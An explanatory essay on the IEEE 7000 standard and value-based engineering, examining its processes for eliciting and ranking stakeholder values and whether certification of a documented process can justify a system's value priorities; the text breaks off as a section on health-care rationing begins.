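# IEEE 7000 and value-based engineering: can a documented process certify an AI system's value priorities?

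## What IEEE 7000 is and what a certificate can attest

IEEE 7000 is a voluntary standard for handling ethical concerns while engineers are designing a system. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, publishes it. An organization that follows the standard asks the people a product will affect what matters to them, ranks the values it finds, and turns the ranking into product requirements. Value-based engineering (VBE) is the design method that puts the standard into practice. Both apply to any software-based product or service, including AI systems.

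The ranking matters because a system that serves several values must sometimes favour one of them over another. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe a system that tracks where customers are inside a fashion shop with an older clientele. Tracking lets staff come quickly to a customer who wants help, and it also collects data on the customer's movements. Two groups of students at the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU Vienna) analysed it. One group had read a published list of ethical principles and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. The other group had read no list but had gone to the shop and talked to customers, and it put helpfulness first, because the customers would accept some loss of privacy in return for service on the spot. (The groups differed both in what they had read and in whom they had met, so the comparison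 cannot show which of the two made the difference.)

There are reasons for either order, and the retailer has to pick one. A regulator or customer who took no part in the choice will want a reason to accept it. The retailer could show them a certificate, but how good a reason that gives them depends on exactly what the certifier checked.

### Origin and scope

Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at WU Vienna, sketched the approach in a 2016 textbook, *Ethical IT Innovation*. IEEE authorised the project on 30 June 2016 (IEEE, 2021). A working group spent five years on the text, with Ali Hessami as chair and Spiekermann as vice chair. IEEE's standards board approved the standard on 16 June 2021, and IEEE published it on 15 September. In November 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.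 The working group has no revision under way, so the 2021 text is still current. Spiekermann also wrote or co-wrote many of the case studies of the method, so a good part of the evidence in its favour comes from one of its designers.

The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), covers the early stages of a product's life, from first concept through design. It is a process standard, so its mandatory clauses, which use the word "shall", concern what an organization does and records. It gives no specific guidance on how to design an algorithm that is fair or protects privacy. It suits products with a known context of use, such as a care robot for a nursing home or an AI chat system for medical advice or language teaching. It is less usable for generic products, such as a computer chip with many possible applications. The standard therefore seems better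 suited to a tutoring product built on a general-purpose language model than to the model itself.

According to the clause on the standard's limits, its processes "do not prescribe what is ethical and what is unethical". Project teams, stakeholder groups and the organization's leaders decide which values the system will serve. Using the standard cannot guarantee an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people who use it, and on whether the organization acts on their recommendations. The same clause also presents the standard as a way to make value choices transparent to users, auditors, "potential certifiers" and government agencies. That transparency lets outsiders examine the choices, but it may not give them a reason to approve.

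### Core values, value qualities and value dispositions

Stakeholders usually express their values through complaints, hopes and stories rather than lists, so the method needs a way to sort what they say. Spiekermann and Winkler set out a three-layer scheme for the "system of interest", the standard's term for the product or service under analysis.

A core value is one that the analysis identifies as central to the system in its context. It is typically something people want for its own sake. In the fashion shop, helpfulness is a core value.

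A value quality is a concrete way in which a core value is achieved or harmed. For example, quick access to a sales assistant is a value quality of helpfulness. The standard's term for this is "value demonstrator".

A value disposition is a system feature that enables or inhibits a value. A big green help button in the retailer's app, which uses the customer's location to summon staff, is a value disposition for helpfulness.

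The scheme comes from the German philosopher Max Scheler's *Formalism in Ethics and Non-formal Ethics of Values*. On this account anything can carry value, including people, landscapes, tools and friendships. A technical object carries a value when its configuration lets that value appear to a user. Spiekermann and Winkler illustrate this with two voice assistants from 2017. When a user said they were sad, a US Alexa device said it wished it had arms to cuddle them. Yandex's Russian assistant replied that no one had said life was a fun event. The disposition in both cases is the dialogue script. Engineers could not install a value directly, but Alexa's script allows compassion to appear and Yandex's allows toughness.

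The layers differ in how easily an auditor can inspect them. An auditor can check whether the app has a help button. Once the app is running in the shop, the retailer can measure whether customers reach an assistant quickly, though this depends on staffing as well as software. Testing the app cannot confirm that helpfulness should be a core value or whether it should rank above or below privacy, because these are judgements.

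VBE is related to an older approach called value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed. Designers who use it alternate between conceptual, empirical and technical studies of what stakeholders value, and it has produced more than 200 case studies. Spiekermann and Winkler credit it with much of what designers know about exploring values, but they object that it never became a repeatable process for companies, with each value traced to a feature of the system. VBE supplies a fixed sequence of steps and the documentation, along with Scheler's account of what a value is. The fixed sequence and documentation make certification conceivable, because an auditor can check a company's conduct against prescribed steps far more easily than against a loose set of research methods.

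VBE contrasts more sharply with published lists of AI principles, as the title of Spiekermann (2021), *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, indicates. Such lists usually call for values like privacy, security, transparency and fairness. Spiekermann-Hoff, in *Value based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, counts 84 of them for AI and objects that none offers systematic guidance on putting principles into practice and that most do not define their principles properly. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, none of the globally accepted lists includes compassion or toughness, the values at stake in the voice assistants. VBE therefore starts from the context and keeps lists out of the early discussions because they might steer people. The organization must still consider existing ethical guidelines when it ranks its core values, and Spiekermann and Winkler expect the law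 and international agreements to raise privacy in the retailer's ranking if stakeholders have put it too low.

### What a certificate can attest

The word "certified" covers several different claims. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), reviewed and confirmed in 2025, provides the vocabulary for distinguishing them. It defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that something, such as a product, process, system, person or organization, fulfils specified requirements. The definition takes the requirements as given, so an assessor who finds that a product meets them has not judged whether they were the right requirements.

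For IEEE 7000, ISO/IEC/IEEE define an audit as an independent examination of work products to assess whether they comply with specifications, standards, contracts or other criteria. Certification may follow an audit. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry that takes its wording from the ISO/IEC vocabulary, defines certification as third-party attestation about an object of conformity assessment, except for accreditation. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. A consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control is not a third party, because ISO/IEC count that as the company checking itself.

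An accreditation body attests to a certifier's competence, while the certifier assesses its own customers. *What is certification?* (2021), from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), explains that accreditation is voluntary in most countries. A company can therefore hold a genuine certificate from a certifier whose competence no accreditation body has confirmed. (The IAF closed in January 2026 and now directs readers to the Global Accreditation Cooperation.)

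Four kinds of certificate are associated with IEEE 7000, and they support very different conclusions about a system's value priorities, the ranked core values meant to guide its design.

A certificate can attest to a person's competence in the method. Austrian Standards, the national standards body, certifies individuals. According to its *Value-based engineering ambassador*, holders understand the methods and content of ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. CEN-CENELEC's *Austrian Standards receives award for Digital Humanism* notes that the certificate also draws on elements of ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI. WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* reports 43 certified professionals within nine months of the launch. A company that employs one of them has somebody who knows how to run the process, but the certificate doesn't show whether the company ran it on a given product,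 or how well.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organization's management system, meaning how it manages its AI work as a whole. Loyalty Juggernaut (2026), a company that sells customer-loyalty technology, announced one in September 2026. An auditor of the management system need not have settled the much narrower question of how one of the company's products ranks helpfulness and privacy.

**Conformity of a process.** A certificate of this kind would attest that, for a particular system, an organization consulted stakeholders, ranked the values, derived requirements and kept records as IEEE 7000 requires. Of the four kinds of certificate, it comes closest to certifying the priorities themselves, because the process produces the ranking. The certifier can confirm that the organization arrived at its ranking in the prescribed way, but cannot use the standard to judge whether the ranking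 is right, because the standard does not prescribe what is ethical.

**Properties of a product.** Here the assessor compares the system itself with set criteria, as in IEEE's own CertifAIEd programme. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* describes the programme's framework as covering transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. VBE could also lead to a product certificate, because organizations can write measurable thresholds into their requirements, and Spiekermann and Winkler suggest that these could later be used for testing and certification. Such a test could show that laypeople understand the retailer's consent screen as well as the retailer said they would. But the retailer would have set the pass mark itself, after it had already ranked the values its own way.

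Much confusion comes from mistaking one of these certificates for another. A buyer who sees "ethics" and "certified" on the same page may well take a finding about staff training for a finding about the product. Process conformity is the hard case, because readers are tempted to infer from the certificate that the system's value priorities are acceptable, and they might be right. Whether that inference is sound depends on how far a good procedure can make its result acceptable.

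### Pure and imperfect procedures

The most helpful distinction here comes from *A Theory of Justice*, by the philosopher John Rawls (1999). Rawls was writing about how a society distributes benefits and burdens, so applying his distinction to rankings of values is an analogy, but the structure is the same.

In what Rawls calls perfect procedural justice, people can define the right result without reference to the procedure, and the procedure is sure to produce it. For example, if the fair way to divide a cake is equally, one person can cut it and take the last piece, and will therefore cut equal slices. Rawls thought such cases were rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

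A criminal trial also has a target, which is to convict the defendant if and only if they committed the offence. No set of rules always achieves this, and a court can carefully follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. This is imperfect procedural justice, in which an independent standard defines the correct outcome but no feasible procedure is certain to reach it.

Pure procedural justice is different in kind because there is no independent standard for a just outcome. If people make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, makes the same point with a lottery, in which no particular winner is the just one and an honest draw makes the result just. For Rawls, the bets must be voluntary, nobody may cheat, and people must place the bets in fair circumstances. Someone must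 also actually carry out the procedure. Showing that fair bets could have produced a distribution does not justify it, since they could have produced almost any distribution.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a procedure can have value in itself, even where an independent standard exists for judging its result, for instance because it gives people a proper chance to put their case. Psychologists have found that people often care more about whether an institution treats them fairly than about the outcome they get. So the retailer may owe its customers a well-run consultation whatever comes of it. A certificate could truthfully record that the consultation was well run, but that would not be evidence that the resulting order of values is a good one.

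If ranking values is a matter of pure procedure, a ranking is acceptable whenever it results from following the steps under fair conditions. An auditor who confirms that the organization did this has therefore established that its ranking is acceptable. To confirm that the conditions were fair, the auditor would need to know who chose the stakeholders and whether they could object to the product as a whole. If ranking values is an imperfect procedure, an organization can follow the steps and still reach an unacceptable ranking, so the same certificate is weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on how often organizations that follow IEEE 7000 end up with acceptable priorities, and measuring that requires a way to recognise acceptable priorities without relying on the process that produced them.

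The standard's wording fits the imperfect reading better. It warns that the process cannot guarantee an ethical system, which makes little sense unless "ethical" means something more than "produced by this process". But the answer may differ between conflicts of values. Rawls describes pure procedure as making an outcome just so long as it falls "within a certain range", and that qualification fits the examples. Data-protection law limits what the retailer may do with location data, however much its customers want quick service, and a ranking that led to a breach of the law would be wrong no matter how carefully people had arrived at it. There may, however, be no choice between a compassionate voice assistant and a bracing one that is correct independently of the process.

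The IEEE 7000 process may work partly like a fair bet, where any result is fair if the rules were followed, and partly like a trial, where the verdict can be wrong even if they were. We need to ask how far it works like each and, where it works like a trial, whether anyone has evidence of how often it reaches the right result.

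## How the standard turns stakeholder values into system requirements

IEEE 7000 defines five processes, one in each of clauses 7 to 11. The project team works out what the system is for and where people will use it. It then collects and ranks values, writes requirements that serve them, and designs the system to address whatever could prevent those requirements from being met. An article in Technology and Society, an IEEE magazine, describes four primary processes, which correspond to these steps. The fifth process, transparency management, runs alongside them and produces the record that an auditor would read.

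The standard describes eight project roles, according to *IEEE 7000*, a summary of its tasks by the compliance vendor The Art of Service. The least familiar is the Value Lead, who guides engineers, managers and outside stakeholders through the work. Spiekermann and Winkler expect a Value Lead to have substantial knowledge of ethics, know the conceptual and technical details of widely accepted principles such as privacy, and have a good grasp of system development. A Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics", in the standard's words. Top management, not the Value Lead, evaluates how important each value is to the system.

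Spiekermann-Hoff gives the most detailed account of the steps, but it predates the final standard and differs from it in places. Its running example is a telemedicine start-up. Patients would talk by video to a general practitioner, who would refer them to a specialist whom other doctors had rated highly.

### Concept of operations and context exploration

In the first process, the team defines the system it will analyse. It can start from a rough idea for a new service or from a product already in use. The team then writes a concept of operations, an outline in words or pictures of what the organization intends the system to do. For the fashion shop, the outline might be that customers carry the retailer's app, the system works out where they are standing, and a sales assistant sees their position on a tablet.

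The team also lists the stakeholders, including people who never use the system but are affected by it. The telemedicine case had 20, including students who might want a sick note on exam day, elderly people without internet access, and young doctors who had not yet earned a good rating. A list for the shop would include customers without a smartphone, who may wait longer for help while staff answer calls from the app.

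Then the team describes the context of use. Spiekermann-Hoff wants the team to visit the place of use if it can, and otherwise to imagine the system in use at scale. The description covers what data the system processes, where the data go, whom they are about, and what those people expect of the recipients. This can expose a conflict before the team asks any questions about values. The telemedicine company, for example, planned to collect doctors' ratings of specialists. The specialists would probably expect it to keep the ratings confidential and not use them commercially, but the company thought it might want to sell something based on them.

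Few companies control everything their product depends on. The telemedicine start-up needed an outside video service and an outside cloud provider, and if hackers broke into the cloud, patients would blame the start-up even if its own systems were well secured. The team therefore analyses how much technical and organizational control it will have, and tries to get access to its partners' systems. Spiekermann and Winkler concede that partners often refuse, so a company may have to give up a preferred supplier or build the component itself. That is a lot to ask of a firm like the start-up, which had a budget for five people. A tutoring product built on another company's language model would have the same problem if its developer could not find out how the model was trained or when it would change.

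For the last input, a feasibility analysis, the team gathers social, legal and environmental information. *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into the Design Process*, published by In Compliance, reports that the standard uses airport security scanners as an example. Manufacturers had built the scanners for speed and efficiency, but many passengers found the body scans invasive. Manufacturers would have missed this problem in a feasibility study that measured only queue speed.

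Spiekermann-Hoff argues that context analysis should begin, at the latest, when somebody trains the system for a known industry or applies it there. This is a response to engineers who object that their technology is too general for such analysis, since a computer vision algorithm could end up finding tumours or guiding military drones. In Project Maven, Google's engineers had the unpleasant experience of discovering late that their general vision technology had a military use. The deadline gives the maker of a general model some time, but it leaves the analysis to whoever adapts the model to a particular job.

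The process produces a concept of operations with its context description. The team compares this value-based concept with any alternatives, resolves the gaps, and decides what further ethical treatment the system needs.

### Values elicitation and prioritization

The second process takes the concept of operations and the stakeholders as its inputs, and produces a ranked list of values that has management's approval. Elicitation means getting people to voice what they value. The team does this with three questions, each of which comes from a tradition in moral philosophy:

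- Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences. Which human, social, economic or other values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale? A customer of the fashion shop might mention less walking, and also a permanent record of her visits.
- Virtue ethics is concerned with character. What would the system do, over the long term and at scale, to the character of the people it affects? A sales assistant might worry that staff would stop noticing customers who hadn't pressed a button.
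- Duty ethics is concerned with principles that people ought to follow whatever the consequences. Which personal maxims or value priorities does the project team see at stake that matter so much that its members want society to preserve them? Somebody might hold that no one should follow a person's movements without that person knowing.

Spiekermann and Winkler describe a broad group of critical stakeholder representatives working through all three questions, even though the duty question refers to the project team's own maxims. In the telemedicine case, the consequences question produced the most ideas, and the character question produced the most original ones.

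All three theories come from Western philosophy, so a team can add a fourth question from the philosophical or spiritual tradition of the culture where people will use the system. Spiekermann-Hoff had required this question, but according to Spiekermann and Winkler, the final standard encourages it where the culture has an ethical orientation that the other three do not capture. Spiekermann-Hoff also argues that the first three questions apply across cultures better than critics suppose, since Confucian and Buddhist ethics have their own ideals of good character and every culture has duties it holds dear. That seems right about the subject matter of the questions, but people in some cultures may not find it natural to divide ethics up in this way.

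Both accounts base the discussion on conditions that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas set out for a fair exchange of reasons. Participants should have equal chances to speak, feel free to question what others assert, and be able to express their attitudes and needs. Hierarchy and hidden agendas usually prevent these conditions from arising by themselves in a company.

People in such a session don't always name every value they raise. One participant in the telemedicine study wondered whether patients would lie to the doctor on video to get a quick sick note, and whether the virtual encounter encouraged "such a lack of accountability". Honesty was just as much at issue, but the analyst had to supply the word. Stakeholders can also use different words for parts of the same value. Those in the study talked about control over health data, security and staying anonymous, and the analyst grouped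 all three as value qualities of patient privacy.

Clustering means naming and grouping stakeholder values. In the telemedicine case, it took several days and reduced 467 potential benefits and harms to 14 clusters, each centred on a core value. The researchers identified core values by counting which ones were named most often. Spiekermann-Hoff warns, however, that a frequent value can overshadow a more essential one that few people mention, and so lets the analyst's judgement override the count. The analyst should then confirm with the stakeholders that the clusters capture what they meant.

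The sorting depends heavily on one person's judgment. Two competent Value Leads could sort the same remarks differently, which matters because managers rank core values and not the qualities beneath them. If a Value Lead files customers' dignity under helpfulness, for example, managers won't compare dignity with privacy. The check with stakeholders would catch an outright misreading, but perhaps not a grouping that only looks sensible.

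The clusters are also incomplete. People sense when something matters to them, but they can't be expected to list everything that privacy involves. A user of a voice assistant will mention the sale of recordings or recording without permission. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds matters few users would think of, such as data quality and the right to move one's data to another provider. So the team does a conceptual analysis, filling out each core value from the law and the philosophical literature, often keeping the established wording. This step partly protects stakeholders who do not know their rights.

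Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the values, considering seven criteria and checking the result against the law and international guidelines. In The Art of Service's list of tasks, the ranking comes before the conceptual analysis, and management's approval comes after the analysis. Managers may therefore first rank "privacy" when that cluster contains only what stakeholders happened to mention. This does little harm if they review the ranking once the cluster is complete, but it does a good deal of harm if their approval is a formality.

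In the telemedicine case, the same 14 value clusters led to different plans depending on which value came first. The researchers advised the company to put doctors' knowledge first. It would then have built a secure platform where doctors discussed difficult cases and shared patient records, and patient privacy would have been among its top five concerns. The chief executive chose equality instead, which meant a lean help desk that kept little data and passed patients on quickly, whatever their insurance status.

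Spiekermann-Hoff recommends that the company's leaders sign a short public statement of the values they have put first. The method also requires the team to consider seriously at this stage whether the company should build the product at all. By the end of the process the team has a set of value clusters, their order of priority and a record of management's approval. These are the first entries in the Value Register, the document that will connect each value to the design.

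### Ethical requirements definition

An engineer cannot build a system that provides "informed consent" without knowing what conditions would satisfy it. The third process starts from the approved clusters and turns each pairing of a core value and a value quality into one or more ethical value requirements (EVRs). An EVR is an organizational or technical requirement that serves values identified as relevant by stakeholders or through conceptual analysis.

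In Spiekermann and Winkler's example for informed consent, users can consent to the processing of their data in an easy and informed way, where "informed" means that the information is instantly accessible and that laypeople can understand it. The adjectives specify how good the consent must be. The team can improve on this by adding a threshold, such as the share of users who must be able to explain afterwards what they agreed to.

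Spiekermann-Hoff recommends thresholds because companies often satisfy a vague requirement in the cheapest way. Many European firms inform customers about data collection in long legal texts that laypeople can hardly follow, or cover half the screen with a consent form until the user gives in. A company could describe either as obtaining consent, but that is harder to do if it has already agreed on a minimum with its stakeholders.

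A single value quality can need several EVRs. The telemedicine example has four for informed consent: meaningful descriptions of how the company processes data, truly voluntary agreement, an easy way to decline, and measures to keep people from agreeing to something they don't understand. A company could describe its data processing meaningfully and still make it hard to decline.

According to The Art of Service's list, the team validates the EVRs with stakeholders and then derives value-based system requirements from them. For example, "Customers understand what the app records" is an EVR, and "the app shows the notice in large type before tracking starts" is a system requirement meant to achieve it. The team evaluates and adjusts both kinds, then traces and records how it will handle each requirement. Numbers in the Value Register link every EVR to its value quality and core value.

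### Ethical risk-based design

In the fourth process, the team develops a design from the EVRs, addressing values in order of priority. Spiekermann and Winkler describe three paths an EVR can take.

The shortest is an organizational measure, which management can take without changing the technology. In the telemedicine case, all five EVRs that Spiekermann-Hoff lists for equality were organizational. A database of excellent specialists helps poor patients only if specialists agree to treat them at a price they can afford, and no feature of the database would secure that agreement.

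A team of engineers can easily overlook this path. In Compliance describes a case from March 2019 in which a robot rolled into the room of Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old man in intensive care in California, and a doctor on its video screen told him that he would die within days. Quintana was hard of hearing in one ear and the robot could not get to the other side of the bed, so his daughter had to repeat the news to him. The article proposes geofencing that alerts the family when a robot is about to enter. But the daughter had said that a human being should deliver such news, and a hospital could arrange that with a rule for its doctors.

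Where management action isn't enough, the team usually analyzes threats and controls. It identifies what could prevent the system from fulfilling an EVR, and writes a control for each of these threats. A control can be a system requirement, a policy or a procedure. Security engineers have long used this technique against hackers and faults, and VBE extends it to anything that could defeat a value, including a confusing screen. The team then builds the controls and the ordinary functional requirements into a prototype and tests it with users. Spiekermann-Hoff also suggests inventing personas, fictional people who represent those the system affects indirectly.

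The third path, a full impact assessment, is for critical values such as health or security, for particularly risky systems, and for cases in which a regulator demands one. The team first asks what would happen to each stakeholder group if the system failed to meet the EVR, and sets a level of protection accordingly. It then examines how likely each threat is, though for many social values nobody can calculate a probability, so the team can only judge whether the threat is realistic. Finally, it chooses controls whose rigour matches the level of protection and records the remaining risk. The telemedicine company would have needed this path for privacy because it handled health data, which the GDPR treats as sensitive.

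The choice between the second and third paths is a judgement about values. A team that underrates a harm will send it down the path with less scrutiny, and may still complete every later step correctly. Auditors should therefore examine the reasons for that choice as closely as they examine the controls.

The process ends with verification and validation, in which the team checks that the design contains the intended value dispositions. The process produces the design and a record, in the register, of the threats, controls and remaining risks. The work continues after launch, because people may use the system in unexpected ways or fail to experience the value the designers intended. If so, the team records this in the register and derives further requirements from it.

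The scheme also works in the other direction, from a running system back to values. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applies VBE's account of values to conversations with a career-counselling chatbot, identifying which values the chatbot served badly and linking each failure to a concrete characteristic of the system. An organization could study its own chatbot's logs in a similar way to find faults that may lie in the pattern of a conversation and be hard to foresee at a design workshop.

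### Transparency management

The fifth process adapts project information management, a routine part of systems engineering, so that the organization communicates more openly with the people concerned. It draws on the documents from all the other processes. According to The Art of Service's summary, the organization sets and enforces rules for transparency and shares information about the ethical content of the system. It also uses a Case for Ethics, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets ethical criteria, to tell people what further information it holds.

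The Value Register is the main working record. Spiekermann-Hoff wants it to show:

- the full set of core values and value qualities, with their priorities;
- which stakeholders took part, and where they agreed or disagreed about particular value qualities and EVRs;
- which executives endorsed the priorities, with their signatures;
- which engineers accepted a given level of risk or control.

The disagreements may be the most useful part for an outsider, because a register that contains only the final ranking looks the same whether everyone agreed with it or half the participants objected. The signatures show who took responsibility for a decision. Spiekermann-Hoff cites Volkswagen, where it took months to establish who had decided to build the software that misled emissions tests, and adds that if nobody will sign for a decision, the team should probably reconsider it.

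All this takes time, which fast-moving software projects often don't have. Customers may also see a paragraph of commitments without the evidence behind it. Spiekermann-Hoff recommends publishing the value mission statement but describes the register as a tool for project managers and later auditors.

### A Value Register for the location tracker

The fashion shop's tracker is simple enough to follow through the whole register. Spiekermann and Winkler supply the two core values, the help button, the staffing measure and the general wording of the consent requirement. The thresholds, threats and other details illustrate how a retailer might fill in the rest.

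| No. | Core value | Value quality | EVR and threshold | Threat | Control or measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 | Privacy | Informed consent | Customers can easily accept or refuse tracking before it starts. In a test, nine out of ten older customers can say afterwards what the app records and who sees it. | Customers tap "agree" without reading, because the text is long and the print is small. | A one-screen notice in large type and plain words. Tracking stays off until the customer chooses, and "no" is as prominent as "yes". |
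| 2.1.1 | Helpfulness | Quick access to a sales assistant | Customers can summon an assistant from anywhere in the shop with one tap. Nine out of ten first-time users manage it unaided. | Customers cannot find the function among the app's other features. | A big green help button on the opening screen, which sends the customer's location to staff. |
| 2.1.2 | Helpfulness | Quick access to a sales assistant | An assistant reaches the customer within two minutes in nine out of ten calls. | Too few assistants are on duty at busy times. | Management hires enough staff and plans shifts around the expected number of calls. |

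The privacy row follows the threat-and-control path. Informed consent is a quality of privacy, and the EVR describes what it would mean for an older customer in this shop. The threat is a common way for consent to fail, and the notice is a control against it. An auditor can trace the notice back to privacy, or start from privacy and find what the retailer did about it. The auditor can also repeat the test with ten or a hundred customers.

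If a regulator required an impact assessment for the tracking, the retailer would have to add to the row what could happen to a customer if her movements leaked or if somebody used them to work out when she was away from home. It might then delete each location as soon as an assistant arrived. A clearer notice wouldn't reduce the harm, because a customer who understood it would still suffer from a leak.

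Helpfulness needs two rows because the help button and the staff serve different functions. The button is a value disposition, which the engineers can install. Staffing, in row 2.1.2, is an organizational measure. If the retailer cuts staff a year later, the button will still pass every software test, but customers will be left waiting for help.

The rows also interact. A customer who refuses tracking can press the green button, but the staff won't know where she is. If privacy ranks first, the retailer should give her another way to get help, perhaps by letting her tap the name of a department. If helpfulness ranks first, the retailer might be tempted to make tracking a condition of using the app, though it would then be hard to call her consent free. The numbering above puts privacy first, and checking against the law might well lead to the same ranking. The team will notice this case while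 filling in the register only if somebody thinks of the customer who says no, which depends on whom the retailer consulted and how carefully it looked for threats.

### What conformity requires

An organization that claims to conform to IEEE 7000 must meet the provisions worded with "shall", which ISO/IEC/IEEE use for requirements "strictly to be followed". "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission, and "can" a possibility. An organization can therefore ignore a recommendation and still conform.

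The standard's introduction lists five helpful conditions, among them an open and inclusive project culture and enough time and resources for the work. Spiekermann and Winkler present these as conditions that organizations must meet. The standard's own wording is weaker, since organizations can apply it "more easily" where such policies exist, and the introduction is formally not part of the standard. An auditor could insist on one of the conditions only if a "shall" in a later clause repeated it. All ten annexes, including those on ethical theories, typical ethical values and control over AI systems, are informative, meaning that they offer guidance, not requirements.

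VBE also covers more than the standard does. Spiekermann-Hoff sets out 14 requirements and 20 recommendations, and the recommendations include setting thresholds for EVRs and signing the register. Spiekermann's *Value-Based Engineering* (2023) is a handbook for companies, which its publisher advertises as the only available guide to compliance with IEEE 7000. Advice from either source is required for conformity only where the standard contains a matching "shall". A company might therefore reasonably say that it practises VBE and mean something stricter or looser than conformity.

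Clause 4, "Conformance", governs claims of conformance and takes up less than a page. The free previews from shops that sell the standard stop in clause 3, but the IEEE Standards Association (2021) provides the full text for free through its GET programme, so a customer or regulator can check a claim against the clause.

Each of the five process clauses lists outcomes as well as activities and tasks, and a project can satisfy one without the other. The retailer could hold every workshop and still end up with EVRs too vague to test, or it could skip a step and still reach a sound set of EVRs. An assessor could go through the 28 activities that The Art of Service lists across the five processes one by one. A useful statement of conformity would name the product and its version, and say whether the assessor examined the activities, the outcomes or both.

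In a 2023 foreword to the British edition of the ISO/IEC/IEEE text, the responsible UK committee reports that it had no opportunity to make technical comments on the standard, which ISO and IEC had adopted by a fast-track procedure. The committee doubts that the standard is useful on its own, because ethical aspects of design are hard to address separately from the rest of a system's life cycle. It also urges users to be careful because few organizations internationally had applied the standard. An assessor in 2023 would therefore have had few earlier cases for comparison.

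## The view that the documented process is evidence of acceptable priorities

The people who developed IEEE 7000 believe that a well-run and documented process gives outsiders a reason to trust the ranking of values it produces. Spiekermann and Winkler have published most of the arguments for this view. A working group chaired by Ali Hessami wrote the standard, and the IEEE Standards Association added a business argument in its launch announcement, published by I-Connect007 as *IEEE Launches New Standard to Address Ethical Concerns During Systems Design*. The announcement recommended the standard to organizations that want to minimise risk and strengthen customer relationships.

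This view is best read as a claim about evidence, since IEEE 7000 includes an express statement that it does not guarantee an ethical system. A retailer that can show how it came to put privacy above helpfulness in its app gives customers some reason to accept that order, beyond what they can see in the app itself.

In Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022), Spiekermann explains that the standard guides developers in making products compatible with the ethical values of the communities that use them. If that is what "ethical" means here, the obvious way to find out whether a product is ethical is to ask the community, and the record of a careful consultation is fairly direct evidence.

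### The argument

Put together, the proponents' writings contain an argument with four premises:

1. The people the system affects, or representatives who can speak for them, said what they valued under fair conditions.
2. Named leaders accepted responsibility for the ranking.
3. Law and human rights limited which rankings were open to the organization.
4. Outsiders can trace each design choice back to a value, and can challenge it.

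If all of this is true, a person who took no part in the process has good reason to accept its ranking of values, even if she would have ranked them differently.

For Spiekermann-Hoff, a fair hearing requires more than a survey of likely buyers. The group should include critics of the product and people who speak for minorities, and executives should not settle the ranking by "brute force" or without the "true consent" of these representatives. But Spiekermann-Hoff recommends in the same passage that the representatives support the prioritization "by and large", which is a much weaker standard than true consent. An organization could meet it with a few people still objecting, and they might be the ones who are disadvantaged, such as customers of the fashion shop who refuse tracking and then wait longer for help.

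The method also requires individual executives to endorse the ranking openly, and they should support only values they would want to become universal. For the telemedicine start-up, the researchers drafted a public statement that committed the company to helping any patient, regardless of money or insurance. An uninsured patient whom the company turned away could have cited that statement against it. Executives who know this have a reason to examine a ranking carefully before they sign it, though they can still sincerely endorse a mistaken one.

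Spiekermann-Hoff calls laws and human rights agreements the "outermost boundary condition" for corporate action, and she requires the team to carry out a risk assessment for any value that they recognise. This partly answers the objection that a community's values may be bad. The residents of a wealthy street might want a doorbell camera that flags visitors by their ethnic appearance. An honest consultation would record that wish, but discrimination law should keep the team from granting it. However, the boundary does not help with choices that the law leaves open, which include many of the conflicts that a ranking has to settle.

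Traceability is the part of the argument that the standard states most directly. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, an organization can use the standard to make its value choices transparent to outsiders, including users, auditors or a future certifier. The working group included a process for managing information because it wanted developers to visibly respect human rights frameworks and regional laws. Spiekermann and Winkler expect an organization with a Value Register to be able to explain afterwards why it made or failed to make a particular decision.

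### Discourse ethics as support

Proponents draw on Habermas's discourse ethics to explain why a fair discussion should make its result more acceptable. Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as participants in an open discussion decided only by the better argument. Anyone who says that a norm is right implies that he could justify it to the people who have to live with it. If his reasons survive their objections, he has justified it, and there is no higher authority to which anyone could appeal.

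Habermas insists on real conversation, whereas Kant let a single person test a principle by asking whether he could will it for everybody. People are poor judges of what matters to others, so an engineer working alone might conclude that he could will location tracking for all shoppers. A customer could tell him that she would rather wait five minutes for help than have the shop know how long she spent in the fitting room.

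Discourse ethics gives stronger support to some of the method's results, such as a minimum rule about consent, than to others, such as the judgement that privacy ranks first and helpfulness second. Habermas's test applies to norms that bind everyone, such as "nobody may track a customer without her consent". He thought that values, meaning what a person or community considers worth having, differ legitimately between ways of life, so nobody should expect universal agreement on them. A ranking agreed in one shop may therefore hold only for that shop, which is consistent with VBE's treatment of values as specific to their context.

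Habermas is also in some tension with Scheler, on whom VBE relies for its account of values. In Scheler's view, values exist whether or not anyone agrees about them. Spiekermann-Hoff gives the example of a chief executive whose belief that privacy is outdated does not stop privacy from being a value. On this account, discussion is a way of discovering values, whereas for Habermas, agreement under the right conditions makes a norm valid.

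This is probably not a serious problem for the proponents. If a ranking can be correct independently of the process, twenty people with different experiences are more likely to notice a mistake than five engineers who share an office. If it cannot, a fair agreement may be the best justification available. Both arguments require a fair discussion, which is hard to audit. For example, if a shop assistant kept quiet at the workshop because her manager was sitting next to her, the register would show only that she attended and raised no objection.

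### Reasonable disagreement and health-care rationing

Health services have faced a similar problem for decades, with higher stakes. Suppose a service can afford either a drug that gives a hundred cancer patients a few more months or cataract operations for several thousand people. Whichever it chooses, the patients who lose out will want to know why they should accept the decision.

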